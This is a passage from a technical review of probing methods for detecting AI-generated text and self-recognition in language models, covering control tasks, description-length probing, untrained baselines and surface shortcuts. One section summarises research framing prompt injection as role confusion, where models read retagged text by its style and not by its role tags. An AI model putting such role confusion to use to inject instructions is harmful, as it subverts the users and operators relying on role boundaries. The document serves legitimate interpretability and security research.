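G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used a design that would also suit probes. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model read its own answers and those of the other four. On average, each model predicted the next token with the most certainty when it read its own answers. Every answer was read by all five models, so one model writing unusually predictable text can't explain this result. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about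 70 billion. In OLMo-3-32B, it appeared after training on example answers, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. It spread to other positions after training on preferences between answers. A probe on a small reader model, or on text without conversation formatting, could therefore miss the effect.

To use the same crossed design with probes, researchers would train a separate probe for each combination of reader and generator. If a probe on Llama's activations identified Llama's texts no better than a probe on Qwen's activations did, that would not be evidence of self-recognition. The readers would have to be of similar size, since a better reader may represent all texts better. There appears to be no published probing experiment of this kind.

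A model's answers can also be much worse than a probe on its activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their chat versions whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Linear probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Laubrock kept each human text and its AI versions on the same side of the train-test split, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. However, classifiers that counted words and short phrases also did well, so the probes may have picked up fairly simple differences in wording. None of the models had written the texts, so the study didn't test self-recognition.

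In Laubrock's pilot study, two commercial models judged messages they had written themselves. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Opus's confidence ratings ranked the AI messages above the human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its low rate of "AI" answers understated how well it could distinguish them. The same problem may affect *Know Thyself?* (2025), which reports that most models rarely claimed any text as their own. But those models also named the exact generator among ten at close to the guessing rate, which a bias against claiming texts can't fully explain. Desai and colleagues found that newer models can often name at least the right laboratory.

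### Who is speaking in a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with markers called role tags around each turn. The tags show whether the text comes from the system prompt, the user, the assistant or a tool such as a web search. Some models also have a role for the reasoning they write before answering. In ordinary conversations, the style of a turn matches its tag, since users ask questions and the assistant explains things. A probe trained on such conversations could therefore learn to detect either the tags or the style.

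Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, removed this overlap from the training data. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the tags of each of the five roles in turn, so the wording was identical across labels. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the role from the activation at a single token. They used 1,250 sequences per model and mostly report results from the middle layers.

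They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and left the tags out of the scores. The table shows the average probability of "reasoning" for the tokens that the model had originally written as reasoning.

| Tags in the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

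With the correct tags, user and assistant text scored only 3% and 5%. The probes therefore worked on real dialogue but hardly responded to the tags they were trained on. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with four models and 200 real conversations. User text retagged as tool output still got a "user" probability of 76% to 88%, and its "tool" probability never exceeded 20%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent tags and style as the same feature. Their results show that the two overlap along the probe direction, but the models could still represent them separately. Suppose a reasoning tag changes the activation by (1, 1) and a reasoning style changes it by (3, 0). Web text hardly varies in reasoning style, so a difference-of-means probe trained on it would find the direction (1, 1). Plain text with the tag then scores 2, and untagged text in a reasoning style scores 3. Along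 the direction (0, 1), the same texts score 1 and 0, so that direction detects the tag regardless of style. In a footnote, Ye and colleagues qualify "the same feature" as meaning overlapping linear projections.

The probability of "system" also fell steadily for tokens further into the sequence, and inserting system tags had no effect on it. Since system prompts normally come first, a probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to label early tokens "system". A builder can test for this by placing the same passage at several positions.

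The activation on a user's word may reflect the coming reply as well as the speaker. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) cites evidence that a chat model already represents the assistant's reactions while reading the user's message. A probe trained on conversations could use such a reaction to recognise user text. It might then miss a user message that calls for no particular response, or mistake a tool output for user text because it does call for one.

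The assistant's turn can also contain more than one kind of speaker. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare responses in which a model spoke as the assistant, played an assigned persona or narrated a story character. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, with more differences at later layers, while the story characters lacked that core. The paper studied selected features and their effects on the model's output, so it doesn't report how accurately the speaker can be predicted. Its results suggest that a probe for "assistant" could score a roleplayed pirate and a pirate in a story differently, even if the model wrote both in the assistant's turn.

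To find out whether a probe relies on tags or style, a builder can take texts by users, assistants and tools and wrap each one in all three kinds of tag. In three of the nine resulting combinations, the tag matches the original speaker, so both kinds of probe would give the same answer. In the other six, a probe that relied only on tags would never predict the original speaker. Training on all nine combinations with the tag as the label, and then again with the original speaker as the label, would show whether the reader model represents the tag and the original speaker separately.

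## Control tasks: does the probe memorise its labels?

If a probe is accurate on held-out texts, it has not just memorised individual training texts. It may still have memorised a pattern found in both the training and held-out texts, such as that essays on one prompt are usually machine-written. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to store many such patterns. A control task estimates how accurate a probe can become through memorisation by training it on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising.

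### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, started with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adverb". They took activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-tagged English.

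The control task gives each distinct word one random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is given the adverb tag, the correct label for "dog" is adverb in every sentence. Tags are drawn in proportion to their real frequencies, so the overall mix stays similar. No rule of grammar connects the words to these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise its tag. For words that never occur in training, it can do no better than guessing.

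Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. The table gives it in percentage points, and mismatches of 0.1 are due to rounding.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
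| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The six probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags but very different accuracy on the random ones. The large networks could memorise a random tag for nearly every word, so they could also have memorised each word's usual part of speech. Their 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar than the linear probe's 97.2%, though the linear probe also memorised a good deal.

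Shrinking the hidden layers to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but lowered it by about 12 points on the random ones. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time.

Selectivity can also change how we interpret differences between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to recover there. Similarly, a source probe could be most accurate on the layer where the prompt or topic is easiest to recognise.

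### Random labels for whole texts

Most texts appear only once, unlike words, which recur. If a builder labels each text with its own coin toss and trains the probe on those labels, the probe can't learn anything about the labels of held-out texts. Its expected test accuracy is therefore 50%, however much it can memorise. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus 50 points, so it adds no information beyond that accuracy.

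Several published studies shuffle the labels as a control. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border from a model's representations of their names. The probes for all six models scored between 49% and 52% with shuffled labels and between 81% and 87% with the real ones, which gives selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37. A country can appear in many pairs, so a probe could have memorised which countries have many neighbours, and shuffling the labels across pairs can't reveal this.

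*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) also shuffles labels but divides the difference by the control accuracy, and gives values above 0.5 as an example of a high score. The accuracy a probe needs to reach 0.5 depends on the number of labels, and is 75% with two equally common labels but only 15% with ten.

Labelling each text by coin toss can still expose mistakes in the procedure. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best test score, they should choose the control's score the same way. The control's best score will be somewhat above 50%, and the excess shows how much picking the best layer inflates the real result.

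The probe's accuracy on the *training* texts is also informative. Hewitt and Liang contrast their design with a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who found that neural networks could fit their training examples even when each had its own random label. If a probe fits random labels on its training texts, it can memorise labels, so its training accuracy on the real ones is not evidence that the language model encodes them.

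### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens for linear classifiers. Take N points in d dimensions, in what mathematicians call general position, which here means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. The number of ways to label the points that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

2 · Σₖ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d.

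For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair, and no straight line can separate the two pairs.

When N is at most d + 1, the sum equals 2ᴺ, so the probe can fit every labelling. A linear probe with 4,096 activation entries as inputs can therefore fit any labels for 1,500 texts, including coin tosses. With 749 inputs, it can fit exactly half of the possible labellings of those texts. With 100 inputs, the number of principal components that Quaremba and colleagues keep per layer, it can fit about one in 10²⁹³.

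A probe with 100 inputs can still partly fit random labels. A least-squares probe would get about 61% of 1,500 random training labels right, because each text shifts the boundary slightly in favour of its own label. A probe with 4,096 inputs may not fit them perfectly if the weight penalty is strong, since Cover's theorem shows only that a separating boundary exists. The builder can measure how well a probe fits random labels by training it on coin-toss labels with the same settings as the real probe.

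Quaremba and colleagues got nearly identical results with and without PCA, so their averaged probe evidently doesn't need the capacity to fit arbitrary labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar comparison, multiplying each activation by a random matrix that leaves only 64 numbers. As the paper points out, the result is not a chance baseline, because the compressed activation keeps part of the original information. But if a probe loses little accuracy after the compression, that accuracy can't depend on having thousands of free weights.

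PCA doesn't stop a probe from memorising the labels of large groups of texts. RAID has eight domains, and if each domain's activations form a tight cluster, the probe has to fit eight points rather than 1,500. Seven inputs are then enough to fit any assignment of labels to domains.

### Random labels for prompts, topics and authors

A control task for whole texts needs something that recurs across texts, as words do in part-of-speech tagging. Researchers can assign a random binary label to each prompt, topic or author and give every text in that group the same label. The probe can then succeed on held-out texts only by recognising the group and memorising its label.

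In an invented example, a collection has 200 essay prompts with ten essays each. For half of the prompts, nine of the ten essays are machine-written, and for the other half only one is. The builder trains a probe on three sets of labels, using both a text-level (random) split and a grouped split by prompt. Each split puts 70% of the essays in training.

| Labels | Text-level split | Grouped split |
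|---|---|---|
| Real source | 93% | 78% |
| Coin toss per essay | 50% | 50% |
| Coin toss per prompt | 95% | 50% |

Under the text-level split, the probe gives 95% of test essays the label randomly assigned to their prompt, so it recognises prompts almost perfectly. If it recalled each prompt's more common source equally well, it would be right about 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the essays, without any information about who wrote a particular one. The selectivity of −2 points shows only that the probe could work this way. Under the grouped split, the probe can't rely on recalled prompts, and its accuracy falls to 78%. The control task that assigns labels by a coin toss per essay doesn't reveal this problem.

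Under the grouped split, the expected accuracy of the control for prompts is 50%, because every test prompt gets a new coin toss. A single run can easily be off, since the 60 test prompts supply only 60 independent labels and the standard error can be as large as 6 points. The builder should therefore average over many sets of coin tosses. Liétard and colleagues repeated their control ten times.

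After a split by prompt, the two sides still share domains and may share authors, so each of these needs its own control. The meaning of the result also depends on the make-up of the data. If every prompt in the example had five human and five machine-written essays, the probe might still reach 95% on labels assigned by a coin toss per prompt, but identifying the prompt would no longer help it predict the real labels.

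A control task for length could group texts into bands 50 words wide and label each band by coin toss. Neighbouring bands would often get opposite labels, which a linear probe can't easily fit. The same probe could still easily learn that longer texts are usually machine-written, so a low score on this control is little reassurance that the probe ignores length.

### Separating recognition from base rates

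*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) uses one control to test whether a probe can recognise a group and another to test whether recognising it helps. The paper studies step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Mehrafarin and Konstas took activations from the model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled an activation positive if the model then answered correctly. A linear probe predicted these labels on held-out questions with an average AUC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen over 25 tasks.

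Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there. The first control gives all activations at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between individual activations and their labels.

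| Labels | AUC, Llama | AUC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The second control tests the worry more directly and gives it little support. Success rates by position account for an AUC of about 0.55, far below the real probes, and all 50 probes beat it. On one task, in which Qwen tracks three objects that people swap, the AUC was 0.71 with random position labels but only 0.53 with shuffled real labels. The probe could recognise positions well there, but this was of almost no use for the real task.

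Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each control probe with the weight penalty chosen for the real probe. This gives the two probes equal capacity, but a penalty chosen for the control might have raised its score, so the reported selectivities could be slightly too high.

The same pair of controls works for a source probe, with domains in place of positions. Assigning one random label to each domain tests whether the probe can recognise domains. Shuffling the real source labels within each domain, separately in the training and test sets, shows what the probe could score from each domain's share of machine-written texts alone. In the invented essay example, shuffling within prompts would give roughly 85% under the text-level split, only 8 points below the real probe.

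If the labels in the main COLING training data were shuffled within each source, a probe that recognised every source perfectly would score 67.9% by guessing each source's more common label. The organisers' own detector is far more accurate than that, but this control can't detect any cue that separates human from machine text within every source.

Control tasks need more care when the probe scores individual tokens. If a person begins a text and a model continues it, later tokens are more likely to be machine-written, and neighbouring tokens nearly always share a label. Shuffling the labels token by token would destroy both patterns. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps whole label sequences between inputs. In one of its tasks, where the model has to track whether a running count is odd or even, the control scored within 0.2 points of the 50% that position alone would give, while the real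 probes were almost perfect. When the goal is to find where machine text starts, the same procedure measures the accuracy available from position alone, which may be well above 50%.

### Counting the effort in bits

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one has found a simple pattern and the other has memorised thousands of exceptions. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that distinguishes them. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending N labels with two equally common values takes N bits. With a probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a label takes almost no bits if the probe was confident and correct, but many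 if it was confident and wrong.

Bob also needs the probe, and its cost has to count. In the online code, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it for the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ),

where the sum covers all labels after the first block and pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A pattern that the probe can learn from few texts gives a short code.

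Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we have 1,600 texts and two possible labels, and that each new block doubles the number of labels Bob has. The table gives the average code length per label in each block.

| Texts | Real source | Coin toss per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 450 | 780 |

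By the last block, the two probes predict equally well, so their final accuracies may be the same. The code for the coin-toss labels is much longer because that probe needed training on most of the prompts before it could predict anything.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E averages over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution from α. Weights that can vary a lot without spoiling the predictions need little precision, so they take few bits to send.

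They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, using a probe with two large hidden layers. The code lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

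The embeddings represent each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on the random tags at this layer, probably because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. The code was still much shorter for the real tags. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags. The ranking of layers by code length was also consistent, while the ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed.

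The variational code also produced smaller probes for the real tags than for the random ones. At the second layer, training pruned the probe's two hidden layers to 75 and 41 units, compared with 308 and 481 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for probe sizes that gave high selectivity.

The online code is easier to use with a source probe because it only requires retraining an ordinary probe on growing samples. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) chose it to measure demographic information in text representations. The builder should keep all texts from one prompt in the same block, or the probe can shorten the code for later blocks by memorising prompts. The weight penalty matters more for code length than for AUC, because code length depends on the probabilities and not just on the order of the scores. With 100 texts and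 4,096 inputs, a weakly penalised probe can make very confident errors, and a few of these lengthen the code considerably.

Quaremba and colleagues found that 50 to 100 labelled texts bring the AUC close to its peak, which suggests that source labels would have a short code. It's hard to see how a probe could reach that AUC with so few texts by memorising hundreds of separate topics.

### Untrained reader models

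Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the reader model with an untrained one. If the probe does equally well on the untrained model's activations, its accuracy doesn't depend on anything the reader model learned.

As a baseline for tagging, Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the result was 96.3% accurate, almost the same as a probe on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). But the selectivity of the probe on the untrained network was only 20.6, against 31.4 for the second layer. They conclude that this probe relied much more on word identity.

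Code length distinguishes trained weights from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of tagging experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices. Accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

Results for an "untrained" model depend greatly on which weights are reset. Both of these baselines kept ELMo's trained embeddings. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset every weight in GPT-2, and a linear probe's tagging accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. Always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%. The models and training procedures also differ, but losing the trained embeddings is the most likely reason for the much larger drop. A paper that reports this baseline should state which weights it reset.

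An untrained reader may be an even stronger baseline for source probes. A random network still turns different tokens into different vectors, and the average of those vectors over a text reflects how often each token occurs. Simple word counts separate some human and machine texts well, as Laubrock found with German texts. If a probe had an AUC of 0.97 on the trained reader and 0.93 on an untrained one, only the 0.04 difference would be evidence of something the reader had learned, although a gap that size could still matter so close to the maximum of 1. The comparison is fair only if both probes use the same pooling, layers and tuning.

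### Objections to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li and colleagues dispute this based on an experiment in which they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself predict the part of speech, instead of training a classifier on its activations. They compared this prompting probe with ordinary probes, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a version with random weights.

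| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the trained model, the prompting probe had the highest accuracy on the control task, 74.48%, and the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points, so it is the worst of the three by selectivity. But on the untrained model it learned almost nothing, which suggests that the probe itself contributes the least to its results. Li and colleagues conclude that control-task accuracy depends on both the activations and the probe, since all three probes did much worse on the random tags when the model was untrained.

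That conclusion is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on it. They attribute the lower selectivity of ELMo's first layer to how easily a probe can recover word identity there, which is a property of the activations. So ranking probes by selectivity doesn't rank them by capacity alone. Selectivity is still useful for judging one probe on one set of activations, because a builder who learns that the probe can recognise 95% of prompts has to deal with that risk whether it comes from the probe or the reader model.

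The prompting result is also weaker evidence against source probes than it looks. A trained prefix changes the activations at every layer, much as the added vector does in *Steer-to-Detect*, so prompting tests an altered model. The prefix may have failed on the untrained GPT-2 only because it needs a working model to steer. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the noise in a random model makes it harder for the prefix to learn the task.

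Another criticism is that selectivity favours weak probes. If the reader model represents a property nonlinearly, a linear probe may miss it and still be the most selective. Hewitt and Liang found a case like this when they trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. The most accurate probes were networks with hidden layers, even after tuning for selectivity, so choosing the most selective probe would have meant accepting lower accuracy. This conflict hardly arises when distinguishing human from machine text, since the nonlinear probes that Quaremba and colleagues tried were no better than linear ones.

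When each text gets one random label, any cue that works on new texts gives high selectivity, even a full stop at the end of every machine text. High selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the probe has found the intended property, though treating it as proof is the most common misreading. Barez and colleagues come close to this when they describe control tasks as random labels for inputs and take high selectivity to mean that the model genuinely encodes the property. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend reporting a control task, using the simplest probe that works, and checking whether the results hold across random seeds and data splits.

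### Which source probes have a control task

Few papers on source probes seem to report a control task. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), which probes for the nationality of the persona behind model-written academic texts, comes closest. Its best probe had a cross-validated accuracy of 96.8%, compared with 49.9% on shuffled labels, so the reported selectivity of 0.469 is just the accuracy minus chance. A control with one random label per prompt would be a better test of memorisation, because persona experiments usually reuse a small set of prompts.

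In the same paper, a classifier that used only surface features of the text was 37.1% accurate. The paper presents this as evidence for the probe, but chance is near 50%, so a classifier that had learned nothing useful should score about 50%. The much lower score suggests that the word cues reversed between the training and test sets, which can happen when two paired texts have opposite labels and one is in the training set while the other is in the test set. The surface baseline may therefore be too weak to support the comparison with the probe.

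Shai and colleagues included a shuffling control in their work on synthetic sequences. Quaremba and colleagues appear to report neither a control task nor an untrained reader, but their results from small training sets make large-scale memorisation unlikely. A control with one label per RAID title or per domain would test for memorisation directly and take little extra work, since only the labels change.

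## Surface shortcuts: does the probe read length, punctuation or format?

In the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts that Kantamneni and colleagues probed, an SAE feature for punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers' probes used the last token's activation, where such a difference is easiest to pick up. Control tasks don't show whether a probe relies on this kind of cue.

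A difference in endings can produce a high score by itself. Suppose 90% of machine texts and 30% of human texts end in a full stop, and a classifier checks nothing else. Pick one text of each kind at random. With probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, only the machine text ends in a full stop, and the classifier ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, the two texts tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. For any yes-or-no property, this simplifies to

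AUC = 1/2 + (p_machine − p_human)/2,

where p is the share of texts with the property.

An ordinary linear probe, which also revealed the flaw, distinguished the human texts from the ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.975. Kantamneni and colleagues don't report retraining it on texts with similar endings, so we can't tell how much of that score depends on punctuation.

Length can be a shortcut too. In the same study, one feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks of sorting news articles. Its automatic description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, but the researchers concluded that it classified texts by length. It also scored 1.000 on a task of identifying short texts.

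### Surface properties alone

The easiest check is to train a classifier on properties that a simple program can count. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) fits a logistic regression to 27 such properties, including document, sentence and word length, vocabulary variety, and the rates of punctuation, digits, capitals and line breaks. The classifier's score on all the properties together estimates how well a detector could perform without using the content. The AUC of each property alone shows which ones provide the shortcut.

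On three sets of arXiv papers, the rates of line breaks, runs of white space, curly quotes and em dashes were enough for AUCs of 0.943 to 0.997. The paper traces the formatting differences to how the dataset builders collected the documents. Document length was a cue in only two of the datasets. These surface features would also be worth checking in DetectRL's arXiv abstracts, where Quaremba and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.85 with only 25 characters of text.

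Vishnyakov and Gaintseva compare SV-Detect with a surface classifier that counts a broader list of features, including em dashes, curly quotes, bold type, connectives such as "Moreover", words such as "showcase", and leftover labels from chat transcripts. A high score from this mixture is hard to interpret, because a preference for "showcase" is part of how a model writes, while a leftover label is a mistake in preparing the data. Fitting separate classifiers to formatting, length and word choice would show which group matters.

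If a surface classifier scores close to 0.5, the listed properties probably don't explain the probe's result. But a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these properties can miss some patterns. If human texts are either very short or very long and machine texts fall in between, length predicts the label well, but a single weight on length is almost useless. Grouping lengths into bands, each with its own weight, solves this. For a last-token probe, the listed properties should also include the final token.

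If the surface classifier does as well as the probe, the dataset can't show that the probe detects anything beyond surface cues. Equal performance doesn't prove that the probe uses those cues, because it may use other cues that predict the same labels. If the surface classifier does well but the probe does better, the builder needs to find out what the activations add.

### What the activations add

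Subtracting one score from the other is a poor way to measure this, because the two classifiers may succeed on different texts. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one classifier on a baseline B and another on B joined with the activation H. The information that the activation adds is

gain = loss(B) − loss(B and H),

where the loss is the average of −log₂ p over held-out texts and p is the probability given to the correct label. In their experiments, B was a word's embedding without context. For a source probe, B would be the list of surface properties. The figures below are invented, and with two equally common labels, guessing costs 1 bit per text.

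| | Reader model 1 | Reader model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, surface properties alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss, activations alone | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Loss, both together | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Simple difference | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gain from adding activations | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Simple subtraction gives the same result for both reader models, even though the first model's activations contain a lot of information that the surface properties lack and the second model's activations contain mostly the same information as those properties.

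Conditional probing halved the measured gap in part-of-speech information between ELMo's first and second layers, a comparison that Hewitt and Liang had left open. With simple subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech beyond the word embeddings, and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Hewitt and colleagues tested five linguistic tasks, including part of speech and sentiment, but not source labels.

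A clear gain means that the activations contain something useful beyond the listed properties, but it could still be an unlisted shortcut, such as a space before every comma. No gain can mean that the activations only repeat the surface properties. It can also mean that the surface classifier was already almost perfect, leaving little to improve, or that the joint classifier overfitted because it has thousands of activation entries as inputs and perhaps only 1,500 training texts.

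The gain also describes the activations rather than the probe the builder plans to use. A probe trained on activations alone can rely on the final full stop even if they contain better evidence.

### Cleaning the texts and retraining

To find out how much a probe depends on formatting and length, the builder can strip trailing spaces and final punctuation, replace curly quotes with straight ones, reduce repeated spaces and line breaks to one, delete Markdown symbols and cut all texts to the same number of tokens. Human and machine texts need identical treatment.

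It helps to score the cleaned texts with the old probe before training a new one. If the old probe's AUC falls from 0.97 on the original texts to 0.78 on the cleaned ones, it probably relied on something the cleaning removed, although part of the drop may come from the cleaned texts being unlike its training data. If a new probe trained on the cleaned texts reaches 0.95, they still contain nearly as much usable information about the source. If it reaches only 0.80, much of the original performance depended on what the cleaning removed.

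In Ackerman and Panickssery's self-recognition study, equalising length alone removed most of the model's ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models.

Cleaning removes only the shortcuts that the builder knows about. Kuznetsov and colleagues inspected the COLING texts by hand and found several that a standard clean-up could miss. Many human texts have a space before a comma or a comma straight after a line break, probably because of how the source datasets were prepared. Texts by GPT-NeoX often contain ellipses with more than three dots. GPT-4o used double line breaks in almost every text, Gemma and Llama 3 in more than half, and people much less often. Merging repeated line breaks would remove the line-break difference but not the comma patterns. A good way to check for remaining shortcuts is to rerun the surface classifier on the cleaned texts, with any newly suspected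 features added.

Cleaning a dataset can also create a shortcut. If the dataset's builder cuts long texts at 200 tokens and leaves short ones alone, most long texts will stop mid-sentence. If machine texts tend to be longer, stopping mid-sentence becomes a sign of machine writing. Dropping texts shorter than 200 tokens and cutting all the others to that length avoids this.

### Matched and reversed texts

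Matching leaves each text unchanged and controls which texts go into the test set. To match on final punctuation, the builder selects texts so that the same share of human and machine texts end in a full stop. Exact matches are rare when there are many properties to match, but the builder can pair each machine text with a human text that the surface classifier scores nearly the same. That classifier should then have an AUC close to 0.5 on the matched set.

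A reversed test set contains texts for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. With 1,000 human texts, 1,000 machine texts and the rates used earlier, the dataset has 100 machine texts without a final full stop and 300 human texts with one. A builder could test on only those, or add other texts to make the reversal milder.

The table compares three imaginary probes. One uses only the final full stop, one uses only style, and one uses both. I assume the style scores follow bell curves with equal spread. In the third probe, a full stop adds 1.5 standard deviations to the score.

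| Test set | Texts ending in a full stop (machine, human) | AUC, full stop only | AUC, style only | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90%, 30% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Matched | 60%, 60% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Reversed | 30%, 90% | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The probe that uses both cues scores best on the original texts but does worse than the style-only probe on matched texts, where the full stop adds only noise. Its AUC of 0.63 on reversed texts shows that it depends heavily on the shortcut but has also picked up something else. An AUC well below 0.5 would mean the shortcut outweighs everything else the probe uses.

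Texts that go against the trend may be unusual in other ways. For example, a machine text without a final full stop may end in a list, or may have stopped at the generator's length limit. The alternative is to edit the texts, for instance by removing the final full stop from each one and comparing its scores before and after. Changing the last token will always change the last token's activation a little, so a shift in the score indicates a serious problem only if it is a large part of the usual gap between human and machine texts.

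Dugan and colleagues used a language model to make more complicated edits. For each of many SAE features, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote texts to remove that feature and change nothing else. The researchers then compared the resulting change in their classifier's score with the change from setting the feature to zero. The two changes had the same sign for 89% to 99% of features in peer reviews and 60% to 81% in COLING texts. The COLING figure was lower partly because many common features there respond to punctuation and sentence boundaries, which are hard to remove without changing the meaning. Simple programmed edits are better for such cues, and they don't add a model's style to the human texts.

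Shortcuts can be found using human texts alone. In each large domain, Kuznetsov and colleagues compared the longest tenth of the human COLING texts with the shortest tenth. They kept the features that ranked in the top ten by difference in every domain, then did the same for human texts with and without each kind of irregular punctuation. All these texts have the same source label, so the differences can't come from machine authorship.

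They conclude that features sensitive to shallow properties barely overlap with those most useful for detection. This is too reassuring, because they sum each feature over all tokens, so almost any feature's total can grow with length, whether or not it makes a top-ten list. Features 8689 and 14919 were especially good at detecting GPT and BLOOM texts. They describe both as very sensitive to sentence length in the main text, but list them under irregular punctuation in the detailed results. Feature 14919 responds to commas after line breaks, an oddity common in the human texts, so its success with BLOOM may come partly from how those texts were prepared.

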